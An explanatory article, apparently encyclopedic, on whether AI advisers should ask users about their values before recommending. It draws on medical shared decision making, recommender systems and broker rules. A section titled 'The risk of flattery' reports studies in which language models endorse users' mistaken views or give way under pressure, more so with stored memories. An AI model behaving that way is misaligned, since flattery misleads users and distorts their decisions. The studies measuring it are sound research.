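# Should advisory AI ask about the user's values before recommending, or only after?

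## The choices open to an assistant asked for advice

An AI assistant that advises someone on a personal choice uses facts about the options and some idea of what the person cares about. It can often look up the facts, but it has to ask what the person cares about, guess, or leave the person to work it out alone. Designers disagree about which of these it should do and when in the conversation. Doctors, psychologists and the engineers who built shopping and film recommendation systems were arguing over versions of this question well before people began asking chatbots about such choices, so much of the evidence comes from outside AI.

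People do bring these choices to assistants, though the measured share varies a good deal with what is counted and where. Anthropic, Claude's maker, analysed about 639,000 conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In roughly 6% of them, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of that group were asking about work and careers. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, applied a different filter to opening messages in public chat logs and kept 16,447 out of nearly 1.8 million, just under 1%.

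### One decision, four conversations

Suppose a person has two job offers and asks an assistant which to take. One job pays $90,000 a year for about 50 hours a week, and the other pays $72,000 for about 36. The assistant can immediately calculate that, over fifty working weeks, the better-paid job brings in an extra $18,000 for 700 extra hours, or just under $26 per extra hour before tax. But it can't calculate whether $26 is worth an hour of this person's evening.

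An assistant that *asks first* withholds its opinion until the person has answered its questions. It might ask what the extra money would be for and what the person would do with fourteen more free hours a week. The person answers that they have a two-year-old and no debts, so the assistant recommends the job with shorter hours and gives that answer as its reason.

An assistant that *infers* recommends a job in its first reply without asking the person anything. It has a record that last month the person wanted help with a nursery timetable and a mortgage application, which point in opposite directions. It weighs these facts itself, and may also consider what people in a similar position tend to choose.

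Under a *draft-first* design, the assistant takes an early, provisional position. It leans towards the better-paid job based on what it knows so far, gives its reasons, and asks what looks wrong with them. The person replies that they would never see their daughter awake, and the assistant revises. It could also present the two jobs side by side, without favouring either, and learn from the person's reaction before it recommends one. Designers of recommender systems have long used a version of this called critiquing, in which the system shows an item, the user objects ("cheaper", "quieter"), and the system tries again.

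An *options-only* assistant sets out pay, hours, commute, prospects and the $26 figure, and may add some questions for the person to consider. It doesn't recommend a job, even if the person asks which one it would take.

Real assistants mix these designs, and some replies fit none of them. Baek and colleagues identified a style of request that is long but gives little usable detail, which made up about one in six requests in their largest set of logs. Models tended to answer these requests briefly and vaguely, without asking a clarifying question. They did ask questions in response to another style that was just as underspecified, so missing detail alone does not explain these replies.

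### Values, goals and preferences

Values are what a person cares about in a decision and how much each thing matters to them. Here, the person is weighing income against free time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values more broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Goals are more specific. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity* counts dignity and self-sufficiency as values, and attending a family event as a goal; the values are the reasons behind the goals. In the job decision, being home by six on weekdays would be a goal. A preference is a ranking of particular options or features, such as this job over that one. It may follow from the person's values, or the person may form it on the spot.

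Patient Priorities Care, a programme for older adults with several chronic conditions, separates values, goals and preferences. *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults* (Tinetti, Costello and colleagues, 2021) describes how a trained facilitator spends 20 to 30 minutes with a patient, beginning with values, through questions such as "When you have a good day, what happens?" The patient then names up to three goals, concrete enough for a doctor to act on. Finally, the patient lists the medicines, visits and procedures that seem helpful or burdensome, which are the patient's health care preferences. Tinetti and colleagues say the process starts with values because they tend to stay stable, while goals shift with life and health.

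Some of what a person wants is non-negotiable. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, built their test scenarios from pairs of a fixed requirement and an open preference. For instance, a smart lock has to be in place within a week, but the buyer may either install it or pay someone else to. In the job case, a minimum income that covers the rent would be a fixed requirement, and an assistant that traded it against leisure would have misread the problem.

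An assistant can learn a person's values and preferences by elicitation, which means getting the person to state them through questions, ratings, rankings or trade-off tasks, or by inference, which means estimating them from behaviour, history, context or what similar people want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, sort the features of a product by what a buyer needs before they can form a preference: only a question, examples, or an explanation. Most people can say what salary they want, but fewer can say how they feel about an open-plan office if they have never sat in one. An offer of share options may mean nothing to them until someone explains how the options work.

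A recommendation is a statement that one option is best for this person. Information only describes the options, but the two are harder to separate in conversation than in theory. For example, the $26 figure is information, but an assistant that opens with it has already presented free hours as something to sell.

### Questions with and without a correct answer

If the person had asked which job leaves more money after tax, the assistant would have needed to know their tax status but not their values. That question has a correct answer that anyone can check the reply against. Which job to take is a preference-sensitive decision, because neither job is better for everyone and the best option depends on what the person values.

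The term "preference-sensitive" comes from medicine. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* contrasts a broken hip, which surgeons universally agree should be repaired, with early-stage breast cancer, where removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour lead to about the same survival. The first operation means losing the breast, while the second means radiation or chemotherapy and a risk of local recurrence. Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick (2009), in *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, call a balance of this kind equipoise, where most people would agree that there is a real choice. They add that patients and doctors both find equipoise hard to accept because it means there is no right answer.

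When nobody finds out what a patient values, the adviser tends to rely on their own opinion instead. In the early 1990s, according to the Dartmouth Atlas Project, 48% of women on Medicare (the US public insurance scheme for older people) with early-stage breast cancer in the region around Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery. The figure was under 12% in Columbus, Ohio, and about 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Women's wishes are unlikely to differ that much from town to town. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon performed nearly all the operations there, strongly favoured removing the breast, and did not offer the alternative.

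Some decisions are more preference-sensitive than others. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* allows that every medical decision is preference-sensitive to some degree, because a patient can always choose to do nothing. Many requests also mix questions of preference with questions of fact. The job choice includes factual questions about tax, travel time and notice periods, which an assistant can get wrong.

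The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If a study measures how often advice leads people to a correct answer, swaying them is a benefit whenever the advice is right. In the choice between the two jobs, no one has a correct answer to check against, and swaying the person may only replace their ranking with the assistant's.

### Decision aids, recommenders and assistants

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that prepares someone for a medical choice. At a minimum, according to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review of 209 randomised trials, it makes the decision explicit, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people clarify what matters to them. The standards body for these tools, whose definition appears in *Empowering patients in decision-making in radiation oncology*, specifies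 that they do not advise people to choose one option over another. Exercises that help people work out what matters to them in the decision are called values clarification. Of the 61 exercises covered in *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013), 46% had patients consider pros and cons, 11% used rating scales, and about half were on paper. Some aids give information alone and leave this work implicit, as *Values clarification in a decision aid about fertility preservation* points out. Whatever patients discover about their priorities from a paper worksheet stays with them unless they tell the doctor.

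A recommender system selects and orders items for each user, such as films, news stories or job adverts, often without being asked. It learns from feedback, which *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divides into explicit feedback, such as a like or a star rating, and implicit feedback, where the system infers preferences from what people do. Collaborative filtering assumes that similar users like similar things, and suggests what people with matching histories chose. Content-based methods suggest items whose features resemble those of items the user liked before. Both rely on a record of past behaviour, which is short for someone who has changed jobs only twice in ten years. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, consider asking users about their preferences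 especially important when their history is this limited.

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. It starts with what the person typed, and may also have the earlier conversation, notes from previous sessions, or tools for searching the web and reading files. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) describe the shift from recommenders that use only logged behaviour to "agentic" ones, which can keep a structured memory, ask clarifying questions and point out trade-offs. Zheng and colleagues observe that assistants increasingly ask before they answer. The questions in their study offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback. A question like this about the jobs would offer a choice between $18,000 a year with late evenings at work and a tighter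 budget with dinner at home. Because it converses, a language-model assistant can follow any of the four designs and switch between them during a conversation.

### What "before" means

People who say an assistant should ask about values "before" may mean any of three moments, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

Asking first can mean asking before giving any information, so that the assistant finds out what matters to the user and only then describes the options. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes an extreme version of this among its comparison systems. One assistant is instructed to ask the user a series of questions, one per turn and with easy answers such as a scale from 1 to 5, before the user gets any help with the task. A separate assistant then receives the resulting profile and does the task. The questions are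 about how the user likes information presented, so they collect preferences about style, not values. A person with two job offers has already read them, so in that case the assistant can only ask before adding information of its own.

Asking "after" can also mean asking after giving the information but before making a recommendation. For a user choosing between two jobs, the assistant explains what a 50-hour week involves and what the pay gap comes to after tax, then asks what matters to the user, then recommends. In decision aids, 85% of the values exercises that Fagerlin and colleagues describe came after the information.

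In its loosest sense, "before" means before the person's final choice. An assistant that drafts a recommendation first still meets this standard, because the user can object while both offers are open. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's rule that patients should decide only after they have enough information applies to that final choice, and doesn't specify when anyone should ask about values.

Two medical models seem to disagree about when to ask, partly because they ask about different things. Patient Priorities Care starts with what matters most to the patient, so a facilitator who asks about a good day is asking about values. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) proposes a consultation in which the doctor explains that there is a choice, describes the options, and then helps the patient explore preferences and decide. A doctor who asks how surgery sounds, now that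 the patient knows what it involves, is asking about a preference between options. A 2017 revision of the Elwyn model, which *Psychosocial barriers and cultural contexts in chemotherapy decision-making* summarises, includes both kinds of question. The doctor asks about the patient's goals at the start and returns to preferences once the patient has compared the options. The models still disagree in part, since Elwyn and colleagues also hold that uninformed patients cannot assess what is important to them, and Patient Priorities Care assumes that they largely can.

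The order matters because of two psychological effects. Anchoring is the pull of a first number, option or opinion on the judgement that follows. Someone who first reads "take the better-paid job" may then value free time less than they would have before. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing or answering, so how the choice or question is presented helps shape it. Someone who has never worked a 36-hour week may have no view of what the spare hours are worth until a question or comparison prompts them to form one. Strong anchoring would be a reason to ask early. But if people mostly construct their preferences, an early question may get an answer they would not stand by after seeing what the two jobs involve.

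## The case for asking about values before recommending

The case for asking first has four premises. First, in a preference-sensitive decision, the best option depends on what the person values. Second, the adviser does not know what the person values. Third, an adviser who recommends anyway has to weigh the options using somebody else's values. Fourth, people tend to follow recommendations, so their choices end up reflecting those values instead of their own. If all four hold, an adviser who does not ask will steer some people into choices that are wrong for them, without meaning to and probably without finding out.

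The first premise is true almost by definition, but people dispute which decisions it covers. Cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate is a standard example. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* that surgery and radiation can damage sexual and urinary function, while active surveillance, in which doctors keep testing and hold off treatment, leaves a man living with an untreated cancer. Medical bodies disagreed about how much room this left for preference. The American Urological Association wanted doctors to consider what patients preferred, but in 2012 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network did not list surveillance as an option for men with intermediate-grade tumours and more than ten years to live. Values can settle a decision only if the facts leave it open, so an assistant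 that asks about them when one option is clearly better for everybody wrongly implies that there is a choice to make.

### What advisers get wrong

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, call a mistake about what a patient wants a "preference misdiagnosis". They cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. In a study of dementia, patients valued staying alive with severe mental decline much less than doctors expected.

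To show why such mistakes persist, Mulley and colleagues compare two women. Linda, who is 58, has breast surgery because someone mixed up the biopsy results, and the pathologist then finds no cancer in the tissue. The hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer and accepts her doctor's advice to have the breast removed. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy to slow the disease, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises she would have chosen the same, but she tells nobody and nothing changes at the hospital. Both women had surgery they didn't need, but only Linda's case gave anyone a reason to correct the error. An AI assistant is even less likely to hear about a mistake like Susan's, since the user may close the conversation long before finding out what the new job is like.

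I would not read the 64-point gap as the error rate of an ordinary consultation, because the figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients report. A doctor who is wrong about the average patient can still be right about a particular patient, but only by asking or listening, which is what the argument recommends. Mulley also earned fees and royalties from decision aids, so he had a financial stake in the argument.

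### Whose values fill the gap

An adviser who doesn't know a person's values doesn't necessarily use their own. Scherr and colleagues point to research in which doctors recommended different treatments to patients than they would choose for themselves. Training and supply can determine the recommendation instead. *Two specialists two recommendations* (2023) cites surveys in which urologists and radiation oncologists disagreed about both what they would choose for themselves and what they would recommend to a hypothetical patient. They also disagreed about which treatment gives the best survival, which is a question of fact, so values can't fully explain the disagreement.

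Mulley and colleagues warn doctors against assuming that the right treatment is the one they specialise in or the one their hospital performs most. In England in 2010, the rate of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable chest pain varied nearly tenfold between local health authorities. They attribute such variation to uncertainty about what treatments do and what patients want. When doctors are unsure of either, local availability seems to have a large influence on treatment.

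Language models have leanings too. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) inferred models' values from their choices in everyday dilemmas and found signs that those values were converging. Their advice might come to favour exploration, autonomy and opportunity over care and stable relationships. A model with that leaning would nudge the person with two job offers towards the $90,000 job. The evidence comes from forced choices by a limited set of models, and an assistant in a real conversation can hedge or ask. Still, a leaning in a widely used model could affect far more people than the surgeon whose taste shaped breast surgery in Rapid City.

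### How far people follow a recommendation

Scherr and colleagues followed 257 men with low- or intermediate-risk prostate cancer at four US veterans' hospitals. Every man received a decision aid. Before seeing a urologist, each man said which treatments he thought he might have if he turned out to have cancer, and answered questions about his interest in sex and his anxiety about the disease. The researchers recorded the appointments, scored the urologists' recommendations, and later checked medical records to see which treatment each man had. They could identify the treatment for 216 men and analysed 211, leaving out five who had something other than surgery, radiation or surveillance.

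Of the men whose urologist recommended surgery or radiation, 82% had one or the other, compared with 5% of those whose urologist recommended surveillance. The recommendations tracked the patient's age and the grade of the tumour, and the men's earlier preferences predicted neither the recommendation nor the treatment. Of 41 men who had leaned towards surveillance, two heard a urologist recommend it. Urologists asked about sexual function or activity in 67% of appointments, but asked how important sex was to the patient in only 12%.

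This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The men gave their preferences before they had a diagnosis, and someone who favours surveillance in the abstract may feel differently after a biopsy finds cancer. Most of the urologists were still in training. Age and tumour grade may have influenced both doctor and patient, in which case some of the 82% would have chosen treatment anyway. When the urologist stayed neutral, only 14 of 56 men had surgery or radiation, although about half of all the men had leaned that way beforehand. The lack of a recommendation seems to explain the difference, but urologists were more often neutral with older men, so the comparison is only rough.

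A later study fits the argument less well, because asking can only improve a recommendation if the adviser uses the answer, and the doctors in this study may not have. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* describes 250 men who used a decision aid before their visit to record how much they cared about survival, quality of life and recovery time. The researchers sorted them into three groups by their priorities. A man's group was not associated with whether he chose active treatment, but his doctor's recommendation was. Either the doctors didn't use the men's answers in their recommendations, or they used them in ways the software couldn't record, which the researchers think might explain why the men were so satisfied with their care.

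Recommendations also seem to influence people more than information does. In *The influence of physician recommendation on prostate-specific antigen screening*, the odds ratio for having a blood test for prostate cancer was 4.98 among men whose doctor had recommended it, and 2.40 among men whose doctor had only explained its benefits. Those figures rely on the men's memories. Patients who follow advice may not have wanted to hand over the decision. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020) surveyed 7,169 patients in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*. They found that 62% wanted to share the decision with their doctor, 32% wanted an active role and about 5% wanted a passive one.

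The evidence on AI advice is thinner. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites one study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another study it cites, people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People can apparently spot a poor argument, but they may find it harder to notice when a good argument starts from someone else's priorities.

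The four premises together support finding out what matters to the user before recommending. They don't require asking before giving information, and Mulley and colleagues give a reason not to always ask first: 40% fewer patients with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they learned about the risk of sexual dysfunction. In their own method, which combines several designs, the doctor starts with a provisional guess based on what similar patients want, explains the options, watches how the patient reacts, and revises the guess. A patient who asks for a recommendation should get one, but a doctor who is still unsure should first say, "I'd like to learn more about what is important to you."

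### Objectives before alternatives

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, wants the question about values to come even earlier, before the person considers any options. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he complains that people usually list alternatives before thinking about how to judge them. He calls this alternative-focused thinking and considers it backward, because alternatives matter only as means to what a person values. In value-focused thinking, which Keeney (2020) describes in *Making Value-Focused Decisions*, people state the decision, identify their values for it, and then create alternatives that would serve those values.

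Keeney argues that thinking about values first can uncover objectives a person had not noticed and shows which information is worth collecting. In his example, people who set air pollution standards tend to focus on parts per million of each pollutant, but asking those affected what they care about would bring up health, visibility and jobs. He thinks the greatest benefit is that people come up with better options than the ones in front of them.

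In the job decision, someone who starts from the two offers will compare pay and hours. Someone who starts from what they want might say that they need to cover the rent and be home for their daughter's bedtime. That suggests a third option, asking the better-paying firm whether they can leave at five and finish their work later in the evening. An assistant that immediately recommends one of the two offers may miss that option.

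This reason is strongest where people can create new options, which a patient choosing between two operations mostly can't do. Asking about values first, as Keeney advises, also doesn't guarantee good answers. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite earlier research which found that people often choose badly because they work from objectives that wouldn't be the most important to them on reflection. If an assistant asks "what matters to you?" only once, the user may name only the objectives that come to mind first. Keeney finds it useful to go back and forth between values and alternatives, so an assistant could follow his advice and still ask again after presenting the options.

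### The rule for brokers

US financial regulation puts a version of this argument into law. Under eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it could be in the best interest of at least some customers. The broker must also have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in this customer's best interest, given their investment profile. The profile includes facts such as age, tax status and other investments, but also objectives, time horizon and tolerance for risk. A broker who recommends a sound but volatile fund to someone who can't bear losses could pass the first test and fail the second.

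The rule doesn't explicitly require brokers to ask first. It does require them to give customers written disclosures about fees and conflicts of interest by the time of the recommendation. But the profile has to come first too, because brokers can't base advice on a customer's tolerance for risk until they know it. Collecting the profile isn't enough, however. *Reg BI and Form CRS*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms' failures under the rule. Some firms had not kept the profile information they collected, and some had recommended risky products in amounts that didn't fit the customer's objectives or tolerance for risk. The second failure resembles one reading of the prostate study with 250 men, in which patients gave their priorities and the advice didn't reflect them.

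The regulation forbidding brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's reflects what lawmakers thought prudent, but it isn't evidence that customers do better. It also addresses a problem that a neutral adviser might not have. Still, a recorded profile lets someone else check the advice against the customer's stated aims. Users can do a similar check when an assistant names the values behind its recommendation.

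### The risk of flattery

The main objection specific to AI is that an assistant may use what it learns about a person's values to agree with or please them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This tendency is called sycophancy, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether it gets worse when the assistant knows more about the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?" They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was at fault, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint at fault. Without context, the models gave such replies 30% to 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile distilled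 from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. For the first three models, the raw chats had much smaller effects (12, 2 and 4 points). Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user.

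In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from a model, labelled whether each claim deserved it, and counted agreement only where the model should have corrected or qualified the claim. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message raised the rate of unjustified agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message. The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

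Stored memories of a user's beliefs can make models more sycophantic. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models such memories and then asked them factual or neutral questions. The median model failed about 97% of the sycophancy tests, and the best failed 59%. Those rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted a model as failing if any one of three answers was bad. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with models that simply read the earlier chat, in conversations where the user had expressed a misconception. Across five models and three memory systems, memory increased sycophancy, and the step that extracts memories from the chat contributed substantially to the increase.

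The results for advice are less one-sided. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 250 personal questions from advice forums, with and without a randomly chosen description of the user. A judge model compared the two replies to each question and rated the personalised one more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. Personalisation made the models gentler but also readier to challenge the user. In debates, where the model was more like a peer, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs.

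Kelley and Riedl used conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, and found no consistent change in how models assigned responsibility. One possible reason is that they never told the models what to do with the description of the user, whereas Jain and colleagues included an instruction to personalise with their profiles. If so, adding the missing instruction would be easier than learning more about the user.

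None of these experiments quite tests an assistant that asks first. The models received personality traits, old conversations or beliefs, and in most cases the users were invented. Akbulut and colleagues come closer, as they had 992 real people discuss relationships with an assistant over five days. One group's assistant had a summary of an intake survey, another's had memories of previous sessions, and a third's had neither. Most changes in how people saw the assistant, including how close they felt to it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. But the survey covered life events, hobbies and personality, so it was far broader than asking what matters in one decision.

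### Tailoring the goal and keeping the facts

Defenders of asking can reply that a person's values should change what the assistant aims for, but not what it says about the facts. If the parent with two job offers says that evenings matter most, the assistant should lean towards the 36-hour job, but it shouldn't overstate that job's promotion prospects to make the choice feel better. Anyone can test this by giving an assistant the same two offers for a user who puts evenings first and for one who puts money first. The recommendation may change, but the estimates of tax, travel time and prospects should stay the same.

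Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing something the model should have questioned, so respecting a genuine preference does not count. They also show how easily training can lead a model to confuse the two. They had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophantic answers, and used the results to train a small model. Models trained on rules emphasising these values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained on the opposite rules. One rule, for "user-centricity", rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". Mulley and colleagues make the narrower claim that patients are the experts on their own priorities. A person can know that free evenings matter most to them and still be wrong about which job leaves more of them free.

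Instructions can help restore the distinction. Pulipaka and colleagues got their best balance by instructing models to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as fact. Withholding memories worked less well because it also removed information the models needed to give useful advice. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

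The reply doesn't address every kind of flattery. An assistant can get each fact right and still mislead by leaving out the unwelcome ones, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omission as a form of sycophancy. A user's goals may also need challenging. In another of Kelley and Riedl's tests, a simulated user kept pressing for something they wanted now at the expense of their own long-term goal. The model gave way more often as the exchange went on, and more often still when the user argued from personal experience. A good adviser would point out the conflict, as Mulley and colleagues tell doctors to do when a patient's choice doesn't fit their stated priorities.

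Declining to ask wouldn't prevent sycophancy, since the models Jain and colleagues tested were often sycophantic even with no information about the user. Asking may even be less risky than relying on a stored profile. Someone asked what matters to them in choosing a job might answer "I want to be home for bedtime", while a stored profile can also include their politics, self-image and mistaken beliefs, most of which have no bearing on which job to take.

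## The case for inferring values instead of asking

When someone asks an assistant to help them choose between two job offers, asking about their values first gives them more work. Supporters of inference think the assistant can often skip these questions, because answering them is tiring and people describe themselves badly, while their behaviour and circumstances often reveal enough about their values.

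Thorough questioning quickly becomes a lot of work. One careful way to learn a person's ranking is to ask which option they prefer in every possible pair, but *m* options make *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking ten jobs would take 45 questions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on robots that assist people with paralysis, included a version of this method that needed 153 comparisons. Participants found it much more burdensome than giving feedback in their own words. That counts against long questionnaires more than against asking, since the easier method still relied on what people said. But users volunteer little in practice. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes stated preferences as highly informative but sparse, which is why designers often turn to inferred ones.

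People may also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of work emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Participants then ranked four factors by how much each had influenced their choices. On average they ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relationship to their choices. The effort of writing the email predicted their choices best. Weighting the four factors by participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly worse than weighting them equally (58.9%). Weights derived from their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

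The difference is small, and participants were less mistaken than the title suggests, because they ranked effort almost as high as urgency. Wanting help with an email is also a much smaller matter than wanting evenings at home. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim in *Behavior Latticing* that people struggle to explain their needs and motives even when asked. They also doubt that users should have to write their own biography to get personal help. The parent in the job example has already asked the assistant about a nursery timetable, so asking whether they have children would be odd.

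### Learning from past choices

Economists often describe preferences with a random-utility model, and recommender systems can use the same model to learn them. It treats each option as a list of attributes, such as pay and hours, and a person's preferences as a list of weights (a vector), one for each attribute. Multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results gives the option a score, *V*. The model then adds a random term for everything it leaves out, such as a dislike of the new manager, and assumes that the person picks the option with the highest total. Because of the random term, it can predict a choice only as a probability. In the common version, called a logit model, the probability of choosing job A over job B is

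P(A) = exp(*V*_A) / (exp(*V*_A) + exp(*V*_B))

This is 50% when the scores are equal, and approaches 100% as A pulls ahead.

If only pay and hours matter, the choice depends on how many dollars an hour of free time is worth to the person. At $20 an hour, the extra $18,000 from the better-paid job outweighs the 700 lost hours by $4,000. At $35 an hour, the lost hours outweigh the extra pay by $6,500. If every $5,000 of advantage adds one point to a job's score, then under the model the person has a 69% chance of choosing the better-paid job in the first case and a 21% chance in the second.

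The assistant doesn't know which figure is right, so it starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights before the assistant sees any of the person's choices. Suppose it considers $20 and $35 equally likely, then learns that the person once turned down a freelance contract offering $11,000 for 400 hours. Under the model, the chance of refusing was 65% for someone who values an hour at $35 and 35% for someone who values it at $20. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to combine these figures with the prior, and now assigns a 65% probability to $35. This lowers its estimate of the chance that the person will choose the better-paid job from 45% to 38%.

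The person didn't have to answer any questions, but turning down one job changed the estimate of their values only a little, and the refusal could have had another cause, such as an unpleasant client. Real systems average out such accidents over many choices, but few people have chosen between jobs many times.

### Starting without a history

A new user has made no choices, so the first recommendation depends entirely on the prior. Designers usually solve this cold-start problem by fitting a model to earlier users' choices, which gives the average weights and how much they vary. A new user starts from the overall average or the average for people of a similar age or income. Collaborative filtering can't help yet, because the new user has no history to match.

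*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that decide when to offer help, but uses simulated personas in place of earlier users. The system first learns from the personas which kinds of preference matter, then adjusts to each real user from light feedback. A new service has no earlier users who faced a comparable decision, so it can't fit a prior to real choices.

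In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead get the prior by describing the choice and the person to a language model and asking it to estimate the person's trade-offs. In one example, the person is a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class in Switzerland and pays her own fare, and the model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. The researchers ask for francs because the weights in a random-utility model have no natural units, which leaves a language model no basis for estimating them directly. A formula then converts the answer into weights. If she would pay 30 francs to save an hour, a minute counts half as much as a franc. Her prior is centred on those weights, with the same fixed spread for every user, and the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule as she makes choices.

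Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven existing datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users from each. Before the system had seen any choices, the language model's prior predicted them more accurately than an uninformed prior in every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. For trips in London, the only dataset of real behaviour rather than survey answers, accuracy rose from 22% to 62%. A model fitted to about 1,200 other London travellers reached 78%.

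A small survey would have done as well as the prior. On accuracy alone, the prior was worth data from about six surveyed users at most, except in the beer dataset. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, it was worth data from 6 to 40. Most of its value came from the language model's general information about the type of choice, and on most datasets a description of the user added little. For American car buyers, accuracy was 52% with the description and 57% without it. In the job decision, a prior like this would reflect that people generally dislike long hours, but might reveal very little about how much this parent dislikes them.

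The language model was also far too confident. The researchers asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off, then had to widen those ranges about sixteenfold before the system could learn properly from users' choices. An assistant that overconfident would have little reason to check its guesses by asking the user.

### Choosing the values that bear on a question

Knowing how a person weights pay and hours doesn't help an AI advise them about a quarrel with their sister. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses broader values that should carry over from one decision to another. They come from a psychological theory that distinguishes 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for the people close to you. To build their profile, a person rates how similar they are to the people in 57 short descriptions. The score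 for each value is the average of its ratings minus the person's overall average, so a positive score means that the value matters more to them than their other values typically do.

For each question, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the person's score for that value and keeps the two highest results. Suppose the parent scores 1.5 for tradition, 1.2 for care and 0.4 for achievement. Tradition is their strongest value but is irrelevant to the two jobs, so its result is zero. Care and achievement are both fully relevant, so they are selected. In the simplest version, the model's instructions name these two values and tell it to recommend accordingly. They also name any relevant values that the person scores below their own average, so that the model gives them less weight. Stronger versions add a small trained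 component for each value, or adjust the model's internal activity while it writes.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on dilemmas written by a language model, using the profiles of 152 real people. Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers measured how closely the resulting ranking of values matched the person's own, with 1 being a perfect match. A small open model scored 0.13 with no information about the person, and the same when given their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. The full profile raised the score to 0.29, while naming only the relevant values raised it to 0.37. Adding the trained components raised it to 0.52 but made the reasoning somewhat worse. Human readers could detect a slight change in emphasis, with the simplest version raising their ratings of the chosen values by 0.19 on a six-point scale.

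The method worked least well for people who put achievement, power or wealth first, perhaps because models tend to give caring and cautious advice by default. A user who cares most about the $18,000 might therefore get less suitable advice than the parent would.

The system infers which values are relevant, but it gets the values themselves from a questionnaire. The results therefore support asking once and inferring afterwards. They do not show whether a profile built from behaviour would work as well.

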